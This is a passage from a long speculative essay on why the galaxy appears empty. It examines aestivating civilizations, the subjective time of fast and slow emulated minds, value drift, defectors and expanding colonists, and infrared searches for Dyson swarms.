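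A cautious civilization would refuse this gamble, because it can only try once. If 10^26 civilizations took it, the average result would be excellent, but nearly all of them would die. Giving less weight to extra computation doesn't solve the problem. If ten times as much computation were only twice as valuable, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 2 × 10^-11 a year, but the civilization's chance of surviving a trillion years at that risk would still be only one in 500 million.

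A cautious civilization could instead set a minimum chance of survival. With a yearly risk of 10^-12 and a minimum of 90 per cent, it could sleep for about 105 billion years and gain a factor of roughly 1,500. A civilization that maximized expected value would face the same risk but sleep for the full trillion years, with a 37 per cent chance of waking. The cautious civilization could also use half of its energy before sleeping. This would only halve its expected gain from the sleep, and would guarantee that it got something.

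### Deciding when to wake

Without the temperature floor, a civilization might never wake, which Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". As the sky's temperature approaches the floor, each further billion years of cooling brings a smaller gain. Eventually even a small risk of loss outweighs that gain, and waking is also the better choice under the expected-value rule.

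The simplest wake-up rule is to wake on a set date. A sealed sample of samarium-147, which has a half-life of 106 billion years, could keep time without any power. After 270 billion years, about 17 per cent of it would be left, although the guards would still need a working instrument to measure it.

Waking at a chosen temperature may be less safe than it sounds, because the temperature is hard to measure. At 10^-8 kelvin, the background radiation has a typical wavelength of about 300 kilometres, so the thermometer would need an enormous antenna. At the de Sitter temperature, the wavelength is several times the distance to the cosmic horizon, and no instrument could detect the radiation.

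Nearby stars will keep the civilization's surroundings much warmer than the background. Dyson estimated that the longest-lived stars will burn out in about 10^14 years, long after either wake-up date. A black object three million light-years from a galaxy as bright as today's Milky Way would settle at about 0.2 kelvin. Galaxies will be dimmer in 270 billion years, but a civilization that woke then without shielding its radiators from starlight could still be millions of times warmer than it had planned.

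Some members may also have a reason to wake early. Suppose two factions each own half of a shared energy store. A faction that wakes first and takes everything doubles its supply. This is worthwhile if it wakes less than 10 billion years ahead of schedule, because the sky takes that long to cool by half. The other faction can foresee this and plan to wake 10 billion years earlier still, and so on until neither dares to sleep. The automatic guards could prevent this, and separate stores, each defended by its owner, would reduce the temptation.

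The civilization's guards would have to keep the same goals throughout. If they build their own replacements every 10,000 years, there will be 140 million generations in 1.4 trillion years. For even odds that their goals never change, the chance of a change in each generation must be below five in a billion. Majority voting can correct random damage to their instructions, but not a change that most of them adopt. A civilization could forbid its guards to learn anything new, but then they might not cope with a danger their makers hadn't foreseen.

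### If dark energy is changing

Both the temperature floor and the wake-up dates assume that dark energy is constant. In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies and quasars, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. DESI's first three years of data, combined with measurements of supernovae and the microwave background, favoured changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue. If dark energy were constant, a disagreement that large would arise by chance about once in 200 cases at the low end of that range and once in 37,000 at the high end.

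Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. Later in 2025, the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated the supernova data behind the highest figure, reducing it from 4.2 to 3.2. An undetected error in one of the data sets could also explain the result, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence also concerns only the past, and nobody knows how dark energy will behave over the next trillion years.

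Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, had already calculated how several kinds of changing dark energy would affect Dyson's scheme. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. If w stays at any fixed value above −1, the horizon's radiation cools as 1/t, with no minimum temperature. Dyson's sleepers only need to cool as t^(−1/2) or a little more slowly, so they could again have unlimited subjective time. They would still need a reliable alarm clock, and because their memory would be finite, they would have to keep forgetting. Freese and Kinney conclude that life might be immortal, though no individual would be.

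A civilization planning one long sleep might be worse off after the change. Once the horizon's radiation sets the temperature, which then falls as 1/t, the civilization has to wait ten times as long to make its energy ten times as useful. With a constant yearly risk λ, its expected gain is proportional to te^(−λt), which is greatest at t = 1/λ. Even a civilization that maximizes expected value would therefore plan to wake at that time, which it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving to reach.

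If dark energy faded away completely in the near future, the sky would cool only as t^(−2/3). A civilization that had planned to wake after 270 billion years would find the sky at about 0.4 kelvin, and would have to wait around 10^23 years for it to reach 10^-8 kelvin. The civilization would have to wake early if dark energy grew stronger without limit, because expansion would eventually tear everything apart. Sandberg and colleagues advise using the energy before then. It would also have to wake early if the universe began to collapse, because the sky would heat up again.

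The guards should therefore keep measuring the expansion and be able to change the wake-up date. The measurements will get harder if dark energy is constant. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched light from outside our local supercluster more than 5,000-fold, and that every further 150 billion years will stretch it by the same factor again. The guards would gradually lose sight of the galaxies they needed to check whether the expansion had changed.

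## Subjective time and change inside a simulated civilization

Dormant minds experience no time while they wait. For minds awake in a simulation, the amount of time they experience depends on the speed-up factor, which is their subjective time divided by the time that passes outside. Some writers think fast minds will turn inward because everything outside happens too slowly for them. But fast minds also fit far more history into each outside year, which gives their civilization more opportunities to change course.

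### How fast a simulated mind can run

A computer simulates a brain by calculating its state one small step after another, so the mind runs faster when the computer calculates more steps per second. The mind can't detect a change of speed without looking outside the simulation.

According to *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*, signals travel along a nerve fibre at about 100 metres a second and through a wire about 2.7 million times faster. A computer the size of a brain could therefore run a mind about a million times faster than ours before signal delays limited its speed. To run a mind a billion times faster, the computer would have to fit into about half a millimetre. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives the general rule that very fast computers must be very small, since light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond.

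Robin Hanson calls a simulated human mind an em, short for "emulation". In *The Age of Em* (2016), he estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth to a million times human speed. His blog post *Fast Em Bosses* explains that brain cells work in parallel and change far more slowly than electronic circuits. A circuit a million times faster than a brain cell could simulate a million cells in turn at human speed, or one cell at a million times human speed, and a subjective year would take about the same amount of computing either way. Hanson puts the maximum at perhaps a billion times human speed, with costs rising steeply before that point.

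Speeding up a mind uses energy sooner without producing more life per joule. A mind that needs 20 watts at human speed needs 20 megawatts at a million times that speed, and the same power could run a million minds at human speed.

Hanson expects brain emulations, or ems, to typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, they can meet in virtual reality without awkward delays if their hardware is within 15 kilometres, roughly the width of a city. At a million times human speed, the limit shrinks to 15 metres. If a ball that wide held a hundred 20-megawatt minds, its surface would have to be at about 2,700 kelvin to radiate their heat. Pipes could carry heat away, and Hanson thinks reversible hardware would use much less energy than a brain running at the same speed, but crowding so many fast minds together would still be difficult.

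### A million years in a year

At a speed-up factor of a million, one year outside is a million subjective years, and one second is more than eleven days. The table also shows how the same events would seem to a mind running ten billion times slower than ours, a speed that might suit a very cold universe.

| Event | Time outside | For a mind a million times faster | For a mind ten billion times slower |
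|---|---|---|---|
| Signal crosses the Earth's diameter | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours | 4 trillionths of a second |
| Light arrives from the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 16 years | 50 billionths of a second |
| News arrives from the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years | 0.013 seconds |
| Probe reaches that star at a tenth of light speed | 42 years | 42 million years | 0.13 seconds |
| Probe crosses the Galaxy at a hundredth of light speed | 10 million years | 10 trillion years | 9 hours |

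*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Nick Bostrom imagines a fast mind watching a friend's dropped teacup drift toward the carpet. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a cup dropped from one metre would seem to take five days to land, and a repair that took robots a month would seem to last 83,000 years. The world would also look dark because, as Sandberg points out, a faster sensor collects less light in each interval. Noon sunlight would seem dimmer than the light of a full moon does to us.

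According to the delay argument, minds that run much faster than human ones will turn inward because communicating with the outside takes so long. Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlement, made this argument in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He noted that Magellan's expedition was out of touch for three years, and asked how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up. A signal takes 2/15 of a second to go around the Earth, which would feel like about 37 hours to a mind running at a million times human speed, so even one planet might be too large for a single society. The physicist Frank Wilczek makes a similar argument in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), reasoning that fast thinking works best in small spaces, so an advanced civilization may "embrace the small".

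A contributor to a futurist mailing list offered a version of this as an answer to the Fermi paradox. *Another Fermi Paradox Paper* describes a scenario in which the stars move a million times farther away while the Solar System stays the same size, and we realize we can never visit them. For fast minds, however, distances within the Solar System would also seem longer. The Sun would be 16 subjective years away at the speed of light, and they would still depend on it, or on something like it, for power.

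The argument also has an economic version. Hanson expects an em economy to double in size every few weeks, and thinks physical transport would seem so slow to ems that it would hugely discourage space travel. If investments doubled every month, a probe that took 42 years to reach its star would have to return about 10^152 times its cost to match them. But no economy could keep doubling for that long. After 266 doublings, or about 22 years, an economy that began with a single atom would need every atom in the observable universe. Growth would have to slow long before the probe arrived, and long-term investments would then look much better. Hanson himself estimates that the em era will last only a year or two, so his argument can explain a short pause in space travel but not billions of years of silence.

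### Why fast minds could still reach the stars

A simulated traveller could slow down for the voyage. At a millionth of human speed, the 42-year trip to the nearest star would feel like 22 minutes, and a paused traveller would notice nothing. The main loss would be social, because friends who kept running at a million times human speed would live through 42 million years during the trip. The traveller could avoid this by sending a copy and staying at home, or the whole society could slow down.

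Probes don't need passengers, and fast minds could leave nearly all the work of launching them to machines. According to *Dyson Spheres, Von Neumann Probes, and Fermi Paradox* (2012), Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a civilization could finish launching trillions of probes within 10,000 years. A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that a long wait matters to an artificial mind only if it makes the outcome worth less.

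Fast minds also need their hardware maintained. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson argues that minds in charge of physical systems should run at speeds that suit those systems. Even a civilization of very fast minds might therefore employ engineers who run at roughly human speed, unless it left the work to mindless machines. Those engineers would be the ones with access to the factories, and for them the nearest star would be 42 years away.

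Henson later became less sure of his conclusion. In 2015, astronomers reported that a star now known as Tabby's Star dimmed irregularly, which most of them attribute to dust. In *Upload/Download*, Henson (2024) considers whether a data centre more than 400 times the area of the Earth causes the dimming. Signals would take about 2.5 seconds to cross it, and he suggests that its inhabitants might run at a slower clock rate to suit the delay. A civilization that wanted to be large could do the same, so the delay argument explains an empty galaxy only if every civilization prefers speed to size and none sends a probe.

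### Very slow minds

A mind in a cold universe might run extremely slowly to save energy, as in Dyson's scheme, but its need for memory sets a practical limit. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving a mind's speed halves the computing power it needs but not the memory. If computing costs c times the speed s, and storing the mind costs m, the total is cs + m. Below a speed of about m/c, slowing down further saves very little. From rough figures for the brain, Hanson estimated that the slowest brain emulations would run at between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. A mind that had run at the middle speed since the Big Bang would have experienced little more than a year.

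The Galaxy would seem small to these minds. Probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light could cross it in nine subjective hours, and the 326 million years that a signal needs to cross a supercluster-sized civilization would feel like 12 days, so the minds would have no reason to find expansion tedious. Danger would be a greater problem, because a reaction that took them a fifth of a second would take 63 years outside. An intruder could arrive, dismantle the power supply and leave before they noticed, so they would need much faster custodians.

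### What changes and what stays fixed

A civilization that runs fast or lasts long goes through a great deal of subjective history, and its people may not keep the values that led them to turn inward. Turnover is one source of change. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so ems (brain emulations) will have to retire within a few subjective centuries as younger ones outcompete them. At a million times human speed, more than 3,000 successive working lives of 300 subjective years each would fit into one outside year. Copying doesn't prevent change, because copies begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences.

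Each generation also adapts to conditions that the last one created. Hanson argues that new attitudes come less from moral progress than we think and more from people adjusting to new situations. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* asks what would give life meaning once technology had solved every practical problem. A 2024 review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor similarly objects that Bostrom concentrates on the values of his own time and culture, although past changes suggest that we are far from a stable culture.

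Because an em can be copied quickly, Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware unless strong global regulation limits copying. Minds that want many copies and work hard to pay for them would then outnumber minds that prefer to enjoy their simulations. As minds compete for computing power, the cheapest new supply might eventually be outside the civilization. The Bayesian Investor review notes that Bostrom mentions this pressure on resources without explaining how a utopia would deal with it.

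Self-editing adds to the drift. Sandberg writes that a person or organization has a "change budget", the amount of change it can absorb before it loses its identity, and that faster information processing uses up the budget sooner. Suppose that each subjective year a person's values shift in a random direction by a thousandth of the distance between their original values and a stranger's. Random shifts partly cancel, so after n years the typical distance is √n thousandths, and it takes a million years for the person to become as different from their original self as a stranger is. If every shift is in the same direction, it takes only a thousand years. At a million times human speed, the million years take one year of outside time, and the thousand years take about nine hours. The person might approve of every shift and still end up with values their earlier self would have rejected.

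Software also offers ways to stay the same that no human society has had. Hanson calculates that ems could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. A civilization could archive its founders this way, protect the files with error correction, and wake the founders every thousand years to judge what their successors had done. Or it could retire each generation and restart the original one. The founders would be identical each time, but they would depend on their successors to wake them and to explain how the world had changed.

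Designers could go further and fix the minds' preferences, or have AI systems enforce the founders' rules. Sandberg mentions a milder arrangement that many human societies already use, in which a slow-changing constitution underlies faster-changing laws, norms and fashions. A fast civilization could give a veto to a council that ran at human speed, but the rest of society would wait 2,700 subjective years for each day the council deliberated.

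Distance makes any such arrangement harder to enforce. Sandberg observes that an empire can't hold a province that can entrench itself before the capital's forces arrive. At a million times human speed, a missile travelling at 10 kilometres a second would take about 40 subjective years to cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. A civilization could respond faster if it had already installed a remote shutdown in each province's computers, but even a signal that could travel straight through the planet would take about half a subjective day to reach rebels on the other side.

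### More history, more chances

If an inward policy has a small chance of being overturned in each subjective century, a fast civilization faces that risk much more often in outside time. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance per century gave an average stay of 100 million years. At a speed-up factor of a million, the average stay is still 100 million subjective years, but only 100 years pass outside. In general, a risk of λ per subjective year becomes sλ per outside year, where s is the speed-up factor. To have even odds of staying turned inward for a billion outside years, a civilization running a million times faster would need a risk below about 7 in 100 trillion per subjective century.

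It's unclear how well a constant risk describes real societies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says that civilizations seem to have a kind of half-life, and that their risk of collapse doesn't appear to rise as they age. This fits a constant risk, but collapse isn't the same as a change of policy. We also can't tell from human history whether such risks depend on subjective or outside time, because for us the two have always been equal. Risks from asteroids and exploding stars certainly depend on outside time, since running a civilization faster doesn't make these events more frequent.

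Speed also makes it harder to complete a reversal. Suppose expansionists take over but need a month outside to build a launcher. They would have to stay in power, or at least keep the project going, for 83,000 subjective years. If their governments lasted 1,000 years on average, with a constant risk of falling, each would have a chance of e^(−83), or about one in 10^36, of lasting long enough. Only about 10^12 successive governments would fit in a billion outside years, so probably none would succeed.

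That calculation assumes that each new government stops the work of the last. An automated factory could keep building after its sponsors fell, particularly if nobody inside was paying attention to it. Firing an existing launcher might take a minute, which is less than two subjective years. A civilization's chances of staying inward therefore depend less on how fast its politics change than on what equipment it leaves ready for use.

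### Running out of new things

A simulated civilization could also run out of new experiences. A computer with N bits of memory has at most 2^N possible states. If it receives no outside input and each state determines the next, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence forever. The inhabitants wouldn't notice, because their memories are part of the state and would repeat too.

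The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the resulting choice *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015). An immortal in a closed system endlessly repeats the same experiences and forgets them, which may not be worth wanting. The alternative, an open system, also has a limited number of states unless it keeps growing. Avoiding forced repetition is a weak reason to expand, however, because each extra bit doubles the number of states, so very little growth is needed.

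No civilization would reach that limit in practice. The longest aestivation schedule that Sandberg and colleagues considered lasted 6 × 10^129 years. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, running at 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second, would perform about 10^188 steps in that time. A memory of 625 bits, about one line of text, has enough states for every step to be different. A single mind stored in 10^15 bits has about 10^(3 × 10^14) possible states.

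But 2^N is a maximum, and a civilization could fall into a loop or a narrow routine long before reaching it. In Perry's (2004) view, someone who stays within a limited repertoire of mental states has only an "Eternal Return", not immortality.

People in a simulation would lose interest long before they ran out of new states, since most states differ in ways nobody cares about. Suppose a person makes one discovery a year, and the nth is worth 1/n as much as the first. After n years, the discoveries are together worth roughly ln n times as much as the first, so a million years would be worth only about twice as much as the first thousand.

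Bostrom considers this problem in *Deep Utopia*, a book about a world where machines can do everything better than people can. According to *Book Review*, an essay about it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he allows that a person might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades. But he thinks simpler pleasures are renewable, and that the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. He compares a civilization that can develop no further to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules. Whenever people ran out of art, they could also slightly change what they find interesting, to notice ever finer differences.

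People in this world might still feel that nothing they do matters. Bostrom's answer includes "artificial purpose", tasks and challenges that an AI designs to engage people's abilities. In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) finds the discussion effective but says Bostrom doesn't settle whether rich experiences would make up for a loss of meaning. This is a large gap for a civilization deciding whether to stay in its simulations, because people who enjoy themselves but find their lives pointless may look for purpose elsewhere.

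A more drastic solution is to alter minds so that they don't get bored. In *Infinite boredom?*, Bostrom (1997) argued that whether a fact is interesting depends on who is considering it, and that the feeling of interest probably comes from activity in a fairly small part of the brain. Humans evolved to find certain things interesting because this helped our ancestors survive. Engineers could make anything else trigger the feeling instead, or even make every idea fascinating. Some characters in Greg Egan's science fiction adjust their own interests in this way.

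Constant interest, like constant pleasure, would no longer guide what people do. A mind that found every idea equally fascinating would have no reason to prefer a new theorem to one it had read a million times. Bostrom thought most minds would instead set their curiosity at whatever level best served their other goals, and that those who wanted more pleasure could increase their pleasure directly. If their main goal was to remain content in a simulation, the best level of curiosity might be very low, and they would lose one motive for leaving.

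Some people would probably keep their capacity for boredom and look outside for relief. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, a day's news from outside would be spread over 2,700 years. Bored people could slow down to human speed to follow events as they happened, but for each day they did so, they would miss 2,700 years with friends who stayed at the faster speed.

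## Defectors within and expansionists outside

An inward turn explains an empty galaxy only if nobody ever breaks away from it. Hart (1975) raised this objection in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* against the "Contemplation Hypothesis", his name for the idea that advanced civilizations prefer spiritual contemplation to space travel. The hypothesis might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega didn't visit us in 600,000 BC, but they might have changed their minds by 599,000 BC, or at any time since. Even if they never did, it wouldn't explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Hart argued that the hypothesis has to hold for every species, at every stage of its history after it learns to travel between stars, and that a mechanism that works 90 per cent of the time isn't enough.

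He had no quarrel with the smaller claim. Our descendants, he thought, might eventually meet a few civilizations that never chose to travel.

The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes, which need only one launch. In 1983, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin called the puzzle the Great Silence and argued that civilizations will tend to differ unless something forces them to conform. His popular article *Xenology* points out that the Earth had only primitive single-celled life for two billion years. A visiting starship careless with its sewage could have changed the planet's history, so civilizations that did not conform must have been absent throughout that time too.

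Suppose 10,000 independent groups could expand, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. For at least an even chance that none expands, each group's chance must be below about one in 14,000. A group can be a species, a colony or a faction, so one large civilization could contain all 10,000. The chance of expansion also grows with time. If a single group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding every million years, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a billion years.

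### When the groups aren't independent

Multiplying the chances is valid only if each group decides independently. If all 10,000 groups inherited their values from one founding population, and their machines copied those values perfectly, they would in effect make a single decision, and the chance that none defects would be 999 in 1,000. Copying errors would make the groups' decisions less dependent on each other. If each group also has a one-in-100,000 chance of drifting towards expansion on its own, the chance that at least one does so is roughly 10 per cent.

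Unrelated species could also have a common reason to stay at home. If there is a one-in-ten chance that some fact of physics makes staying compact best for every species, the chance of universal silence is at least one in ten, however many species there are. Smart proposes such a reason, though even his rare "developmental failures" would be a problem in a large enough population. Neither dense nor cold computing provides one, because more matter would still be useful.

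Enforcement is the other way to get uniform behaviour, and Sandberg and colleagues assign it to the aestivators' guards. In the example, an average of ten of the 10,000 groups would try to expand. Enforcers would have to stop about 93 per cent of attempts to have an even chance that no group gets away, and 99.9 per cent to have a 99 per cent chance.

### Selection at the frontier

Once a few groups have left, competition between them shapes what follows. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch N seeds towards other oases. If one seed in A survives the journey, each colony founds N/A new ones. The model assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies choose for themselves, and that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it.

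If N/A is greater than 1, some colonists can pull ahead by launching earlier with fewer seeds, without dying out. The rest must do the same or find the oases taken. This continues until N/A falls to 1, when the frontier is moving at the highest speed anyone can sustain. On average, only one seed from each oasis then survives to found another. A small advantage in speed is enough, because a lineage averaging 11 per cent of the speed of light will reach a star 1,000 light-years away about 900 years before one averaging 10 per cent.

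Selection also favours tougher seeds. With a constant risk per light-year, halving the risk reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to its square root. If a trillion ordinary seeds are needed, a million with half the risk would be enough, as would a thousand with a quarter of the risk.

The people who stayed in their simulations have no influence on this process, however many there are. Miller's resisting groups have to outbreed the people around them, but colonists at a frontier leave those people behind.

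Strong coordination could prevent this kind of selection. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Restoring control later would be hard. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because the colonists already travel at the highest sustainable speed.

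Selection also needs many generations. Colonists who cross the Galaxy's disc in hops of ten light-years go through about 10,000 generations. *Space races* points out that a civilization could instead send probes over very long distances, with few generations and much less evolutionary pressure. The values of the first to launch would then matter more than competition.

Hanson's model allows large quiet regions behind the frontier, full of unused resources and with lone oases like ours, because the few stragglers are in a hurry to catch up. An untouched Earth is therefore weaker evidence than Hart supposed that nobody has passed this way. But if colonizers had passed, we should still see a wall of colonization at some distance from us, and find fewer of the resources that support rapid growth than natural processes would produce.

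### The small cost of leaving

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes sending probes directly to other galaxies instead of spreading through a long chain of colonies. A civilization that can collect a star's whole energy output would need only hours to power the launches.

A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 1.4 × 10^19 joules. The Sun emits enough energy in under four seconds to match that of a hundred million such probes, one for each of a hundred million galaxies. Even if braking and engine losses multiplied the energy needed by several thousand, a few hours of sunlight would supply it. Building collectors to capture this much of a star's energy would take much longer, but an inward-turned civilization might already have them to run its simulations.

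A defecting faction therefore needs control of the collectors for only an afternoon, or for far less time if one galaxy will do.

If travel between galaxies is possible, more groups also have to stay at home. Armstrong and Sandberg say their result makes it less likely that alien life is common but happens to be absent from our galaxy. If a million galaxies within reach of ours each contained 10,000 independent groups, each group's chance of expanding would have to be below about 7 in 100 billion for it to be more likely than not that none did.

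### Attack and defence

A civilization under attack has the advantage of fighting at home. Sandberg and colleagues think that the automation needed for expansion would also let defenders build almost unlimited local stockpiles. An attacker has to bring everything across interstellar space. By Hart's figures, a fusion-powered ship that accelerates to a tenth of the speed of light and brakes at the end must start with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

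A large attacker has a different advantage, which is that its reinforcements arrive at an ever faster rate. Its call for help spreads at the speed of light, and the surface of the sphere reached by the call grows as the square of time. This advantage applies particularly to an old civilization trying to crush a rebellion inside its own territory.

Sandberg and colleagues combine the two advantages in a footnote, using Lanchester's square law, in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Suppose the defenders hold a sphere of radius r, with value and forces proportional to r³. Each defender destroys attackers at a rate α, and reinforcements arrive at a rate ηt², where η is the efficiency of transport. The attackers can't build up a force until ηt² exceeds αr³, so the defence holds for a time

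t ∝ α^(1/2) r^(3/2) η^(−1/2).

The attacker's total spending grows as t³, which is proportional to α^(3/2) r^(9/2) η^(−3/2).

The footnote prints r^(2/3) for the time and r² for the resources spent, apparently because someone inverted the fraction 3/2. With the printed exponents, the resources needed to conquer a domain grow more slowly than its value, so small domains are the ones not worth attacking, and the paper suggests that a large civilization might overlook small newcomers. With the corrected exponents, doubling the radius of a rebel domain makes it eight times as valuable, but conquering it takes about 23 times the resources, so enforcers should instead act early. The model also assumes that all the defenders can fight at once. If only those near the surface can, the resources needed rise in proportion to the domain's value, and size gives no protection.

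Two mature civilizations that meet at their borders would be evenly matched, since both would have been expanding at the limit set by physics. They could fight, keep a border or merge. Either could also threaten scorched earth, destroying its own resources so that an invader gains nothing. If those resources are worth 1,000 times the cost of the invasion, the defender has to destroy more than 99.9 per cent of them to make it unprofitable. The threat is hard to believe from a civilization that needs those resources to run its simulations. It also fails against an enemy that wants the resources destroyed. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and meets one that plans to maintain a great deal of it.

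Cosmic expansion would eventually protect civilizations from distant enemies. According to the paper, colonizers leaving now at half the speed of light can reach places that are currently up to about 4 billion light-years away, and at 99 per cent of light speed, about 13 billion. Everyone farther away is already safe from them. But expansion doesn't separate galaxies that gravity binds together, so it never protects a civilization from rivals in its own cluster.

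### Outposts for people who stay in

A civilization that wants to be safe in its simulations needs to know what is happening far outside them. If an outpost at distance d spots an attacker travelling at speed v and sends a signal home at light speed c, the warning time is d(1/v − 1/c). An outpost 100 light-years away gives a century's warning of an attack at half the speed of light, but only a year's warning at 99 per cent. A century's warning of the faster attack requires outposts 9,900 light-years away, around a region containing something like a billion stars.

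The civilization would need weapons as well as warning of an attack. If rebellions are easiest to stop when small, its guards would also have to watch every place where one could begin. Automated custodians could do this work. Most of the civilization's activity would still be inward, but it would control a large volume of space.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that guards might ban launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization. The simplest policy would be to stop new intelligent species from appearing, but our existence shows that nobody has done this here. Any guards in our region must therefore intend either to limit our technology or to admit us to their system eventually.

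### Hiding instead

A civilization without guards might try to avoid notice. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may extinguish species that advertise themselves. Alternatively, species may keep quiet because they fear this, whether or not the danger is real. Fear alone is open to Hart's objection, because one fearless species would break the silence. Selection explains the silence better, because it would eliminate such exceptions. But if other civilizations destroy the conspicuous ones, they must be able to reach the stars while remaining hard to see, so the explanation depends on at least one civilization that looks outwards.

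Hiding a small simulated society would be fairly easy, because the Earth naturally radiates about 750,000 times as much heat as the eight billion simulated minds in the earlier example would. Hiding the planet would be harder. The Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for more than two billion years, so anyone looking for living planets had plenty of time to find it before humans existed. A civilization could move to the sparse outer halo of the Galaxy, where Sandberg and colleagues think nearly any number of civilizations could hide if they used almost no energy, but this would require interstellar travel, which people who wanted to stay at home had hoped to avoid.

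Concealment protects a civilization much less against settlers than against hunters. A hunter has to know where to aim, but settlers who try every star will arrive whether or not they have noticed anyone.

### What infrared telescopes have found

Waste heat at 300 kelvin from a civilization that collects starlight is brightest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at such wavelengths.

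The Ĝ survey (G-HAT) used WISE to examine about 100,000 galaxies large enough in the sky to show a shape. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith et al., 2015) reports some unusually red galaxies but no clear sign of engineering. The survey relied on infrared colours, and ordinary dust can produce the same colours as waste heat, so it could rule out only civilizations that used at least 50 to 80 per cent of their galaxy's starlight.

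Newer searches are more sensitive but cover fewer galaxies. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, studied about 20,000 galaxies and put the upper limit on waste heat at 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of starlight, for temperatures of 150 to 600 kelvin. They counted all the infrared light as possible waste heat, so the limit is conservative, but the method can't identify candidates. They also excluded galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or an active black hole. A galaxy full of machinery might have the same colours, so the search could have missed it.

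Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in part *V* of the Ĝ series, instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each of 129 galaxies, using brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm of collectors would dim a galaxy's starlight and add a matching amount of infrared heat. To test the method, they added artificial swarms to the data, and could detect those that absorbed 4 to 5 per cent of the light in galaxies that no longer form many stars. They could explain the light of every real galaxy without a swarm.

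If a fraction f of galaxies had swarms, the chance of finding none in a sample of N would be about e^(−fN), which falls to 5 per cent when fN is 3. For 129 galaxies, this gives an upper limit on f of 2.3 per cent. Allowing for swarms that their method would miss, Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that use a quarter of the galaxy's starlight.

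If fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain such a swarm, the average number of groups per galaxy that have broken out and built one must be below about 0.026. In the earlier example, with 10,000 independent groups in each galaxy, each group's chance of having done so would be below three in a million. The more civilizations there are, the lower each one's chance of having left home must be, unless the ones that left don't collect starlight on that scale.

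Project Hephaistos looks for the same heat around single stars in our own Galaxy. *Project Hephaistos – II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) found seven candidates among about five million stars, all of them red dwarfs that seemed to have collectors capturing 7 to 17 per cent of their light. *Project Hephaistos – III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) added three more and found that all ten were ordinary mature stars, with no sign of being young, as stars with so much dust usually are.

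The heat from at least two of the seven Dyson sphere candidates comes from background galaxies. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope and saw a distant, dusty galaxy almost directly behind each star. WISE's images were too blurred to separate them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that one type of dusty galaxy is common enough to account for all seven by chance. The remaining candidates still need sharper images, but they are no longer good evidence of engineering.

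None of these searches could detect a small or cold civilization. Even 0.3 per cent of the light of a galaxy like ours is the output of about 100 million Suns. Curtis and colleagues can detect only swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin, and a civilization near the temperature of the microwave background would radiate mostly at wavelengths of about a millimetre. They describe an earlier search for such cold emission that found nothing in roughly three million galaxies, but it could detect only completely enclosed galaxies. A civilization could also escape detection by using only dim red dwarfs, which are numerous and last much longer than the Sun but supply little of a galaxy's light. As Ivliev notes, the searches are evidence against loud galaxy-wide civilizations but don't rule out quiet expansion by machines.

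### How many quiet civilizations for each loud one

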